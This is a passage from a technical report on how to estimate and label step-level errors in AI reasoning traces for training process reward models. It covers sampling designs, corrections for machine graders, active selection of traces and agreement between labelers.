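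The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. It means that if one section of a trace is flawed, any other section has a 28% chance of being flawed, compared with 8% if the first is sound. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that errors cluster in neighboring steps in tasks that require a model to track a changing state. The error rate was 8.9% after an error and 3.1% after a correct step, which implies a correlation of about 0.06 between neighboring steps. *FoE* (2026) attributes such clusters to root errors, whose wrong values or assumptions the model keeps reusing. Differences in difficulty between problems would add to the correlation, because a hard problem can cause errors anywhere in its trace.

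A project can estimate ρ by checking two random sections in each of 400 pilot traces. If 10% of sections are flawed, both sections would be flawed in about four traces if errors were independent, and in about 11 if ρ were 0.2. These counts are small, so the estimate would be rough.

If traces differ in length, checking one section per trace requires weighting each result by the number of sections in its trace. Otherwise, long traces will count too little. This method also measures the share of *sections* with an error, which doesn't determine the share of *traces* with an error. A section error rate of 10% could mean that one trace in ten is wrong throughout or, if errors are independent, that 81% of traces contain at least one error. A project that needs the share of flawed traces should use the first-error protocol instead.

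### When understanding the problem takes most of the time

The comparison so far leaves out the extra time needed to understand 400 problems instead of 25. Let u be the time it takes to understand a problem, measured in section checks, so that u = 4 means understanding a problem takes as long as checking four sections. Checking k sections in each of T traces then takes T × (u + k) in the same units. The table shows the total time needed to reach a standard error of 1.5 points, again with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2.

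| | 1 section per trace | 4 sections | 8 sections | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces needed | 400 | 160 | 120 | 100 |
| Cost if u = 1 | 800 | 800 | 1,080 | 1,700 |
| Cost if u = 4 | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,440 | 2,000 |
| Cost if u = 16 | 6,800 | 3,200 | 2,880 | 3,200 |

One section per trace and whole traces cost the same when u = nρ ÷ (1 − ρ), which is 4 in this example. When problems take longer than that to understand, reading whole traces is the better of the two. But a number in between usually beats both. The cheapest choice is roughly

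k = √(u(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

or two sections per trace when u = 1, four when u = 4 and eight when u = 16.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of u for a related task, checking summaries against source documents of several thousand words. Without highlighted hints, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall, but 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses of a summary. The extra time totals about six minutes, enough to check nine more clauses. If u were also 9 for reasoning traces, it would be best to check six sections per trace. Olympiad problems probably take longer to understand than grade-school problems, so a project should time its own checkers before deciding.

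### Judging a passage without the rest of the trace

A late passage usually depends on earlier results, so the checker has to either trust them or trace them back. In the 20! solution described earlier, for example, the multiplication in step 16 is correct, but one of the numbers it multiplies is wrong because of the mistake in step 3.

In a *conditional* judgment, the labeler checks whether a passage is correct, assuming the results it uses are correct. In an *absolute* judgment, the labeler checks the passage against what is true. One of the solution's 16 steps is wrong when judged conditionally (6%), and three are wrong when judged absolutely (19%). The conditional rate measures how often the model makes new mistakes, and the absolute rate measures how much of its reasoning a reader can rely on. Anyone who publishes an error rate should therefore say which kind of judgment it is based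 on.

Conditional judgments suit spot checks better because the checker doesn't have to verify the earlier work. They should also reduce the design effect, since a mistake counts once no matter how many later sections rely on it.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*. They call a mistake in the step itself a *native error* and a valid step with a wrong premise an *accumulation error*. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. Mukherjee and colleagues had language models check each step of a solution given either everything before it or only its premises.

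The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, Llama 3.1 70B, on solutions to grade-school problems with wrong final answers:

| Type of step | Everything before it | Premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% |
| Native error | 61% | 75% |
| Accumulation error | 12% | 58% |

When the model saw less text, it found more errors but also rejected more correct steps. The large gain on accumulation errors came from a change in method. The model saw only a step's premises and judged whether the step followed from them, and a program then traced the premise links to find valid steps that relied on wrong ones. A project can use the same method to decide whether a step is correct, not just whether it follows from its premises, without further reading. This only works if someone has judged all the premises, and in a spot check, most premises are in sections nobody has read.

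This experiment tested 2024 models on short solutions. It is unclear whether people also check more accurately when they see less text, and research on translation suggests they may not. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations of Chinese news. The translators preferred the human version in 86 of 189 choices between isolated sentences, which is not significantly different from chance, and in 104 of 178 choices between whole articles. In one article, the machine had translated an app's name in three different ways. Each name was plausible alone, so only a reader of the whole article could see the inconsistency. A checker who sees one section of a proof could similarly miss that the model has changed the meaning of a symbol or dropped a case.

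One compromise is to show the checker some context and make the rest available. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes a setup in which evaluators saw each source sentence with its neighbors and could open the whole document. For a reasoning trace, the equivalent would be to show the sampled section with the results it uses and a link to the full text. DeltaBench already includes something similar, a short summary of each section that GPT-4 wrote when it divided up the traces. But a summary may present a wrong result as established, so it is safe only for conditional judgments.

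Software can also help a checker trace results back to their premises. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, four of nine experienced users said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions in a plain trace. The team's tool, ReasonDiag, draws these connections and flags possible errors for a person to review. It flags a factual claim even when a web search finds no evidence either way, so people have to dismiss some false alarms. Interviews with 16 users suggest the tool makes long traces easier to understand and errors easier to find.

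A checker may also need to trace an error back to classify it. *AudioProcessBench* gives a step that relies on an earlier error the same type as the original error whenever possible. If a model wrongly hears a dog bark and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps count as errors about which sounds are present. A checker who sees only the later step can't apply this rule.

The closest test of checking random passages is Krishna and colleagues' study of summaries. Three annotators judged every clause of 120 summaries, and the team then calculated what the scores would have been if each annotator had judged only a random part. Judging half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as full labeling did, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation of scores between annotators was 30% to 40% higher.

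This result is encouraging, but the annotators had judged the whole summary, so their verdicts on the sampled clauses drew on everything else they had read. Almost all of them also said they needed to read the entire source document. The summaries contained many errors, and Krishna and colleagues warn that partial labeling may work less well when errors are rare. None of these studies tested whether people can judge sampled sections of a long reasoning trace as accurately as people who have read all of it.

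### Correcting a machine grader with a few human labels

A model can grade every section in a collection, but the error rate estimated from its grades will be biased if it raises too many false alarms or misses too many errors. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small random sample of human labels to measure and remove this bias.

Suppose a grader judges one section from each of 10,000 traces, and people check 400 of these sections at random:

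| | Person finds an error | Person finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the section | 32 | 28 |
| Grader passes the section | 8 | 332 |

The grader flags 60 of the 400 sections (15%), while people find errors in 40 (10%), so the grader's rate is 5 points too high. If it flags 16% of the other 9,600 sections, the corrected estimate is 16 − 5, or 11%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, because the same bias affects both of the grader's rates and the subtraction removes it on average.

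The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 1.5 points, the same as for the 400 human labels alone, so adding the 10,000 machine labels hasn't made it more precise. The grader disagrees with people on 9% of sections, and these disagreements add about as much noise as the extra data removes.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adding a factor λ, which controls how far the estimate relies on the grader:

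estimate = (human rate in the sample) + λ × (grader's rate elsewhere − grader's rate in the sample)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and is the original method when λ = 1. The best value depends on how closely the grader's labels follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.49. The estimate becomes 10 + 0.49 × (16 − 15), or 10.5%, and the standard error falls to 1.2 points. Reaching this precision with human labels alone would take about 620 checks.

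When machine labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and machine labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive this rule in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* for comparing translation systems, where the correlation is between differences in the systems' scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.61, so the saving is about 37%. A mediocre grader saves much less. The automatic metrics that Saldías and colleagues used on their development data correlated with human scores at 0.28 to 0.47, which would save 8% to 22%.

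Another approach uses the grader's true positive rate t (the share of flawed sections it flags) and false positive rate f (the share of sound sections it flags). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates to estimate how often a model fails. If θ is the true error rate, the grader flags a share q = θt + (1 − θ)f of all sections, so

θ = (q − f) ÷ (t − f)

In the example, t is 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80, f is 28 ÷ 360 ≈ 0.078, and q is 0.16, so θ is about 11.4%. If the grader is little better than chance, t − f is close to zero, and small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in θ.

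Labeling a fresh random sample for each new model is safer than measuring t and f once and reusing them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction of this kind can remain unbiased on a different set of outputs, given an assumption about how the grader behaves. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small sets of human labels make the corrected estimates unstable, and that a grader's accuracy may vary between the models it grades. For example, a new model may write more convincing errors, which would lower t.

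### Checking uncertain sections more often

The 400 human checks don't have to be spread evenly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own chance of selection and correct for the differences afterward:

estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ ÷ πᵢ]

In this formula, fᵢ is the grader's label for section i, yᵢ is the human label, πᵢ is the section's chance of selection, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person checked the section and 0 otherwise. If a section had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and the checker finds an error that the grader missed, the correction counts 20 times, to stand in for similar sections that nobody checked. If all the chances are equal, this is the original prediction-powered estimate.

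Every section that the grader might have misjudged needs some chance of being checked. If a project only ever checks the four most suspicious sections, it can't correct for errors in the rest, however it weights the results.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 independent sections are flawed. The grader is wrong on 30% of the 1,000 sections it is unsure about and on 1% of the 9,000 it is confident about. The table compares three ways to allocate 400 checks.

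| Unsure sections checked | Confident sections checked | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 1.0 points |
| 150 | 250 | 0.76 points |
| 308 | 92 | 1.0 points |

The best allocation makes each section's chance of selection proportional to the *square root* of the grader's chance of being wrong. The last row makes it proportional to the chance of being wrong, which leaves too few checks for the sections where the grader is confident. The few errors found there then get such large weights that the whole gain disappears.

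The grader's uncertainty is only an estimate. When Saldías and colleagues concentrated their picks where automatic metrics predicted the most variation, the average error was 23% to 25% higher than with random picks. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also finds that poor uncertainty scores make the estimates noisy, and proposes moving the selection chances closer to equal when the scores are unreliable. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several graders with different costs, so that a project can use an expensive grader only where it is worth the price.

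Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, but their data come from opinion surveys, a census and protein research. Gao and colleagues tested their method on translations. Neither group applied the corrections to sections of long reasoning traces. Duan and colleagues worked with agent traces and used disagreements between two models to decide the order and depth of expert review, but the experts still checked every machine label.

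DeltaBench would allow a first test, since it has human labels for every section. Researchers could hide most of the labels, estimate the error rate across the collection from the remaining labels and a machine grader, and compare the estimate with the true rate. This would show whether the statistics work on long traces, but not how missing context affects the labels, because the people who made them had judged the whole trace. To measure that effect, new checkers would have to judge the same sections without having read the rest of the trace.

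## Choosing which traces to grade

Active selection, the last of the four designs, saves labor by using a model to choose which traces people grade. Random sampling is right for estimating an error rate, but it often wastes labor when the goal is to train a PRM.

### Why a random trace often teaches little

Under the binary cross-entropy loss described earlier, the size of the correction a PRM receives for one step is proportional to |q − y|, where q is the PRM's score and y is the target. If the PRM gives 0.99 to a sound step, the difference is 0.01. If it gives 0.99 to a faulty step, the difference is 0.99, which is 99 times as large. A labeler may need just as long to confirm the sound step as to find the faulty one.

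Most steps from a capable model are correct, and a decent PRM already scores most of them highly. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 565,096 machine-labeled solutions to problems with images. Only 3.57% of the steps were labeled negative, and 7.67% of the solutions contained both correct and incorrect steps. A PRM trained on a random quarter of the solutions did only moderately worse than one trained on all of them.

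Li and colleagues then compared three subsets of that size: a random one, one that favored solutions with a mix of correct and incorrect steps, and one made up of the solutions whose steps had the lowest success rates in rollouts. The mixed subset was the best and the random one was the worst. The low-success subset had slightly more incorrect steps than the mixed one, but many of its positive labels were doubtful, because a step counted as correct if even one of 16 rollouts reached the right answer. Training on just 10% of the data, selected by a rule that favored mixed solutions with reliable labels, matched training on all of it.

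This rule relied on labels that already existed, so it saved computing time but no grading work. A project choosing traces for people to grade has to guess which ones contain errors before anyone has read them.

### Filtering on the final answer

The final answer is the easiest clue to check. When Uesato and colleagues collected first-error labels on grade-school problems, they had the model solve each problem 96 times and kept only those where its most common answer was wrong. Annotators then graded three solutions to each. The most common answer was wrong on 22.3% of the test problems, so a filter like this would discard more than three-quarters of them.

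This rule selects problems, so some of the graded solutions may still have had correct answers. A project can instead grade only the traces with wrong answers, which saves a lot of labeling when the model is strong. In the earlier example of 16-section traces with a 2% chance of an error per section, 28% of traces are flawed. To find 100 flawed traces in a random sample, labelers who stop at the first error would grade about 362 traces and read about 5,000 sections. If a script first removed every trace with a correct answer, they would grade 100 traces and read about 810 sections.

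That comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 262 error-free traces in the random sample would also have supplied training labels and because the calculation assumes that every flawed trace ends in a wrong answer. The filter also needs an answer key, so it can't be used for proofs. And it treats all wrong answers alike, so labelers may spend their time on blunders that the PRM already detects.

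### Convincing wrong answers

For phase 2 of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues looked for wrong answers that the PRM did not detect. They repeated the following loop for ten generations:

1. The solution-writing model produces N solutions to each problem.
2. A script checks the final answers and sets aside the correct ones.
3. The current PRM scores the remaining solutions.
4. Labelers grade the K solutions with the highest scores.
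5. The team retrains the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

Lightman and colleagues call the selected solutions "convincing" wrong answers. If a PRM scores a solution with a wrong answer at 0.9, it must have overrated at least one step, and a labeler can identify it. A wrong solution with a score of 0.01 also contains an error, but the PRM has probably already detected it. This argument fails only when the script marks a correct answer as wrong, which happened occasionally.

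The team tried taking the top K solutions to each problem and the top K across the whole dataset. Taking K per problem keeps the problems varied, but it can send labelers unconvincing solutions, because the PRM may have given low scores to every wrong solution to an easy problem. The 20! solution described earlier, which reached a labeler in generation 9 with a PRM score of only 0.011, may be an example. Taking the top K overall avoids such cases but concentrates the labels on the problems that the PRM handles worst.

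### The 2.6-fold estimate

Lightman and colleagues tested a simpler version of the loop in their small-scale experiments, where their large PRM stood in for human labelers. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They then built training sets with N solutions per problem. The highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers made up 80% of each set, and the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong, made up the other 20%. The 20% kept the data from leaning too heavily toward wrong answers.

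PRMs trained on these sets did better than PRMs trained on random solutions. Lightman and colleagues compared the slopes of lines fitted to the two sets of results and estimated that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient, meaning that 1,000 selected solutions worked about as well as roughly 2,600 random ones.

At the largest size, 200 solutions per problem, the selected data performed slightly worse than its own trend predicted. The team's best explanation is that picking 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 leaves little room for selection. Some problems may also have had too few wrong answers. The rule requires 160 per problem, but a model that solves a problem 90% of the time produces only about 100 wrong answers in 1,000 attempts.

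Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selecting PRM between rounds. Training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better than those produced without retraining. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence. The 2.6-fold estimate therefore supports choosing convincing wrong answers but not retraining between generations, which the full-scale project did throughout phase 2.

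Using a PRM as the labeler could bias the estimate in either direction. A person probably takes longer to label a subtle error than an obvious one, but the large PRM doesn't, so the saving in human hours may be smaller than 2.6-fold. But the large PRM will also give high scores to some of the wrong solutions that a small PRM scores highly. It would then label every step in those solutions correct, so the selected data would contain more false labels than a careful person would have produced, and the experiment would understate the value of selection.

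### Selecting by uncertainty

A project without an answer key can select the traces that a PRM is unsure about. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, built a PRM called ActPRM with many scoring heads. The heads share one language model but start from different random settings, and each gives its own probability that a step is correct. ActPRM applies two tests to each step:

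- The *mean* of the heads' scores is between 0.05 and 0.95, so the PRM as a whole is not confident either way.
- The *spread* (standard deviation) of the scores is above 0.005, so the heads disagree.

A trace goes to the labeler if any step meets either condition. The tests stop at the first predicted error, which is the first step with a mean below 0.5. Labelers skip later steps under a first-error protocol, so doubt about those steps is no reason to select a trace. The table applies the tests to four invented traces of three steps each.

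| Trace | Means | Spreads | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | Skip |
| B | 0.99, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.001, 0.004, 0.002 | Label, because of the mean at step 2 |
| C | 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.001, 0.012, 0.002 | Label, because of the spread at step 2 |
| D | 0.99, 0.03, 0.60 | 0.001, 0.004, 0.050 | Skip, because step 2 is a confident error |

The researchers tested ActPRM on 100,000 solutions. With half of the labels, it scored 67.3 on ProcessBench, matching a PRM trained on all of them and beating random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3%. Its final score was 68.0, after using 62.5% of the labels. Using only the mean or only the spread gave worse results than using both. The researchers chose the two thresholds from 12 combinations by their ProcessBench scores, so the best result is slightly optimistic, but most of the other combinations also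 outperformed random selection.

In a larger trial, Duan and colleagues applied ActPRM to 1,061,763 solutions and kept 563,030 for labeling. Further training on these raised its score to 75.0, then the best for a PRM of its size. To check whether the gain came from selection rather than from the pool of problems, they trained one PRM on 256,000 of the selected solutions and another on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. The PRM trained on selected solutions did consistently better. About half of the whole pool had passed selection, so a comparison with rejected solutions alone would presumably have shown a larger gap.

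Training loss was also higher on the selected solutions, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign that these solutions were more informative. But mislabeled data would also raise the loss, and a labeler is most likely to be wrong on borderline solutions. The labeler was again a model, QwQ-32B, which scores 81.6 on ProcessBench and so makes a fair number of mistakes.

The rule would need to change for long traces, because one doubtful step is enough to select a trace and longer traces have more chances to contain one. If each step independently has a 2% chance of looking doubtful and the PRM predicts no error, the rule selects 18% of ten-step traces but 91% of traces with 117 steps, the average that *TRACES* found for one model on MATH problems. A project could instead rank traces by their share of doubtful steps and take as many from the top as it can grade.

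### Where ProcessBench scores stand now

ActPRM's 75.0 is now well below the best result. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.2 for a model with only 4 billion parameters. The table combines scores from that paper with those of ActPRM and GPRM, a PRM from November 2026.

| Grader | Labels used to train it as a grader | ProcessBench F1 |
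|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| ActPRM | Machine step labels on selected solutions | 75.0 |
| GPRM-14B | Machine analyses, then hard cases from PRM800K | 75.8 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Verdicts on 3,200 whole solutions | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

Fan and colleagues introduce TIPS, in which a model reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only that last prediction, but the step labels also improve, apparently because checking the steps is a good way to reach the right verdict. The model scored 60.3 before this training. Its score after training is much higher than the 64.3 that Jia and colleagues got from verdicts alone, though the base model is also newer.

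TIPS, which uses no step labels, is therefore an alternative to carefully selecting traces for step labeling. It is the cheaper way to train a grader for problems like these when a script can supply the verdicts. Fan and colleagues expect it to work less well when the correctness of the steps doesn't determine the outcome. For proofs, someone still has to supply the verdicts.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer example of selection. It judges each step in light of the later steps as well as the earlier ones. The researchers first trained it on solutions with planted errors, then ran a second round, using reinforcement learning, on low-confidence cases, long solutions and late errors picked from PRM800K. The second round raised the 4-billion-parameter version's score from 72.3 to 74.3, but it changed the training method as well as the data, so the gain can't be credited to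 selection alone. It also reused existing labels. A project starting from unlabeled traces would have to predict which ones contain late errors, and when a prediction was right, the labeler would have to read further to reach the error.

ProcessBench may also be too easy to separate the best graders. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, found that most of the reasoning models they tested had F1 scores above 90 at telling whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error. They attribute the high scores to the solutions, which came from models without extended reasoning and contain more elementary mistakes. Their F1 combines precision and recall, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the table.

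### Selection with human experts

Wu and colleagues used active selection with human labelers. They ran their verifier on each solution several times, and each run output either the first wrong step or a verdict of no error. The *consistency* of these verdicts is the share that match the most common one. If four of eight runs output step 3, two output step 5 and two output no error, the consistency is 0.5. In each round, experts graded the solutions with the lowest consistency, and the team retrained the verifier on the new labels. The team also sent the experts a small share of high-consistency solutions, in case the verifier was consistently wrong about them.

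The project collected more than 40,000 expert annotations. On a test set from the same project, the base model's verdict was exactly right for 61.7% of solutions, compared with 60.9% for a verifier from an early round, 64.4% for a later one and 71.9% for the final one. The later verifiers had both more data and better-chosen data, so these figures don't show how much selection contributed.

The experts also graded condensed versions of the traces rather than the originals. A language model first rewrote each trace as a short, linear solution, leaving out failed attempts and repeated calculations. That makes grading far quicker, but the labels may miss errors that the model behind the original trace made and later abandoned.

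A direct test of selection would give two groups of labelers the same number of hours, one to grade selected traces and the other to grade random traces, and then compare PRMs trained on the two sets of labels. The experiments with machine labelers make it likely that the selected traces would produce the better PRM. They can't show how much better, because labeling effort was measured in labels, not hours.

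### Savings in labels and savings in hours

If a selected trace takes 1.5 times as long to grade as a random one, a 2.6-fold saving in labels becomes a 1.7-fold saving in hours. ActPRM's saving of half the labels would save no grading time if the selected traces took twice as long to grade.

ProcessBench, which used three to five annotators per solution, gives some idea of the extra work. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues published imply the following averages:

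| Problem set | Annotators per flawed solution | Annotators per error-free solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 3.8 | 3.3 |

A project that moves from random solutions toward flawed solutions to hard problems will therefore probably need more annotators per label. These averages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded because, after five people had annotated each one, no three agreed. Favoring borderline traces would probably increase that share.

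Selection can also make grading quicker. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of error per section, a labeler who stops at the first error reads an average of 8.1 sections of a flawed trace and 13.8 of a random one. Convincing errors may come later than average, and they surely take longer to recognize, so the net effect on time is hard to predict. It can be measured in a pilot that times labelers on a few dozen traces of each kind.

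The way a rule spreads its choices over problems also affects how much preparation labelers need, because a labeler who grades three traces on the same problem has to understand it only once. A rule that takes the top K traces overall does not account for this unless the project groups the selected traces by problem before assigning them.

Selection also requires generating more traces than people will grade. At DeltaBench's average of 4,418 tokens per trace, generating 1,000 candidates for each problem takes about 4.4 million tokens per problem. Lightman and colleagues worked with much shorter solutions, so a project with long traces may have to use a smaller pool.

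### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

Grading only traces with wrong answers excludes every trace that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. In ProcessBench, such traces ranged from 3.5% of correct-answer solutions on grade-school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found that no model had a notably higher rate than the others.

Newer models also make such errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines physics traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15.6% of those with correct answers contained a false step. Wu and colleagues estimate a rate of 7.0% in a large set of reasoning-model solutions. The makers of that set had checked only the final answers.

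How much a filter misses depends on how often the model answers correctly. Let a be the share of traces with a correct answer and f the share of those that contain an error. If every wrong answer comes from a flawed trace, the filter misses

a × f ÷ (a × f + 1 − a)

of all flawed traces. The table shows the result for three values of f taken from these studies.

| Correct answers (a) | f = 3.5% | f = 15.6% | f = 51.8% |
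|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 13% | 34% |
| 80% | 12% | 38% | 67% |
| 95% | 40% | 75% | 91% |

Some of these combinations may be rare, since a model that solves 95% of a problem set probably reasons well on it. But as accuracy rises, grading only the traces with wrong answers catches a smaller share of the flawed traces, unless flawed reasoning behind right answers becomes rarer at least as quickly as wrong answers do.

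The missed traces are also the ones for which a PRM is most useful, because a script can already reject wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested how well eight language models could find errors in the physics traces, with and without being given the correct answer. Having the answer raised the share of flawed traces they detected by 30 percentage points when the trace's answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement when it was right. A grader trained only on traces with wrong answers could acquire a similar weakness, although no one has tested this directly.

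### What selection does to an error rate

Only 13.2% of the phase 2 solutions in PRM800K ended correctly. This low share results from the selection loop and is almost no indication of the model's mathematical ability. Selection also distorts estimates of h, the chance of an error in a step that follows a sound prefix, because the selected solutions are those that a PRM scored highly.

Lightman and colleagues avoided this imbalance by training their outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution is correct, on 100 random solutions per problem. If they had trained it on PRM800K, it would have learned that almost no solutions are correct. They also tried adding random solutions to the selected ones, but this didn't improve the model.

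The large PRM rated individual steps slightly too highly, even though it was trained on mostly wrong solutions. This may be because about three-quarters of the step labels were still positive.

A benchmark comparison can be biased if one of the graders under test was used to select the traces. Suppose the test set consists of wrong solutions that PRM A scored highly. PRM A will do badly on them by construction, and PRM B may look better only because its mistakes are different. The designer should select traces with a grader that isn't part of the comparison, or with a rule that uses no grader.

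### Keeping some of the sample random

The simplest remedy is to choose some of the traces to grade at random. Random traces reveal errors that the selecting model can't detect and include correct answers that a filter would exclude. The 20% share in Lightman and colleagues' experiment served a different purpose, since it consisted of the most convincing remaining solutions. High-scoring solutions with correct answers could enter the training set, but low-scoring ones had little chance of being included.

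If every trace has a known chance of selection, the weighting described for spot checks can also undo the bias in an estimate. Each graded trace gets an *importance weight* of 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, of which 200 have wrong answers and 800 have right ones. The project grades a random half of the wrong answers and a random twentieth of the right ones:

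| Final answer | Traces | Graded | With an error | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Right | 800 | 40 | 6 | 20 | 120 |

The error rate appears to be 76% (106 ÷ 140) without weights, but it is 32% (320 ÷ 1,000) with them. As with spot checks, weights can't correct the estimate if the rule selects only the top K traces.

The weighted estimate is unbiased but not very precise. Its standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, whereas 140 traces drawn at random from the same 1,000 would give about 3.7. Most of the labels went to traces with wrong answers, which were almost certain to contain an error, and too few went to traces with right answers, which might or might not contain one. Grading 20 wrong answers and 120 right ones would reduce the standard error to about 2.4 points. Someone training a PRM to find errors might still prefer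 the original split, because it has 106 flawed traces and the new split would yield only about 38.

Weights are less useful in training. Multiplying each trace's loss by its weight would restore the original balance of easy and hard cases, which selection was supposed to change. Each right answer in the example would count ten times as much as each wrong one, so one mislabeled trace could have a large effect.

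Whatever its training data, a project should set aside a random test set before selection and never let the selecting model change it. The project can use this set to check whether a PRM trained on difficult traces still works on ordinary ones, and to get an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If the traces come from a strong model, the set will contain few errors. If 28% of traces are flawed, a test set of 200 has about 56 flawed traces, and for a PRM that finds the error in half of them, that measured share has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. A project that needs a more precise comparison can add flawed traces from another source and report accuracy on flawed and error-free traces separately, as ProcessBench does, so that the extra errors don't change the apparent balance between the two.

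## How accurate partial labels are and when to pay for a second reader

The savings calculated so far assume that labelers notice every error they read, but in practice they miss some. Under a first-error protocol, a labeler who misses the first error keeps reading and may mark a later one as the first.

### How one missed error spreads

Suppose a trace of 16 sections has errors in sections 5 and 11, and the labeler has an 80% chance of catching each one on reaching it. The label has three possible outcomes:

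| Label | Probability | Wrong prefix labels |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Section 11 | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 | 6 (sections 5 to 10) |
| No error | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 | 12 (sections 5 to 16) |

If a reader misses the error in section 5 and marks section 11 instead, sections 5 to 10 get positive prefix labels that should be negative. The average is 0.16 × 6 + 0.04 × 12 = 1.44 wrong prefix labels per trace. Under full labeling, each miss makes only one step label wrong, for an average of 0.4 per trace. Full labeling loses this advantage if a developer converts the step labels to prefix labels, because a miss in section 5 then produces the same six wrong labels.

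A labeler who mistakes a sound section for the first error stops reading too early. Uesato and colleagues reproduce a correct solution in which an annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as the first error. Such false alarms are more likely in longer traces. If a labeler wrongly marks 1% of sound sections, the chance of reading an error-free trace of 16 sections without a false alarm is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%.

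An error-rate estimate needs only a verdict on each trace, so marking the wrong section of a flawed trace doesn't affect it. The trace with two errors has a 96% chance of counting as flawed, although the label is in the right place only 80% of the time. But a strong model's flawed traces mostly contain a single error, and a labeler who misses it records the trace as clean, which lowers the estimate. False alarms raise it. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of error per section, 28% of traces are flawed. A labeler who catches 80% of errors and wrongly marks 1% of sound sections would report about 34%, because sound sections far outnumber errors.

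### How often labelers agree

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which usually doesn't exist until the labelers produce it. Project teams therefore measure how often two independent labelers give the same label. If each is right with probability a and their wrong labels never match, they agree with probability a², so 92% agreement implies about 96% accuracy.

That 92% is the figure that Uesato and colleagues report for the first wrong step in grade-school solutions. They also report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

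κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeler kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the first wrong step, kappa was 0.915, close to the raw agreement of 92%, because two labelers choosing at random from many steps would rarely pick the same one.

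When annotators judged whether traces with right answers were sound, they agreed on 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply that annotators passed about 89% of the traces. Two people who each passed 89% at random would agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), so 87% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest is probably because the task is harder. Uesato and colleagues observe that a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, while errors behind a right answer can be subtler.

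The 92% is also slightly too high because the team had already removed annotators who agreed with others less than 75% of the time on the same problems. This excluded four of the 21 annotators and 21% of the labels. The team expects the effect to be small, since most annotators had either high or low agreement.

Annotators agree much less often on the exact step when the material is harder. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, six annotators independently read 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. They disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, which is common in long traces. The team settled on a rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

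ProcessBench covers a wider range of difficulty. The table gives the share of solutions on which the first three experts all agreed:

| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
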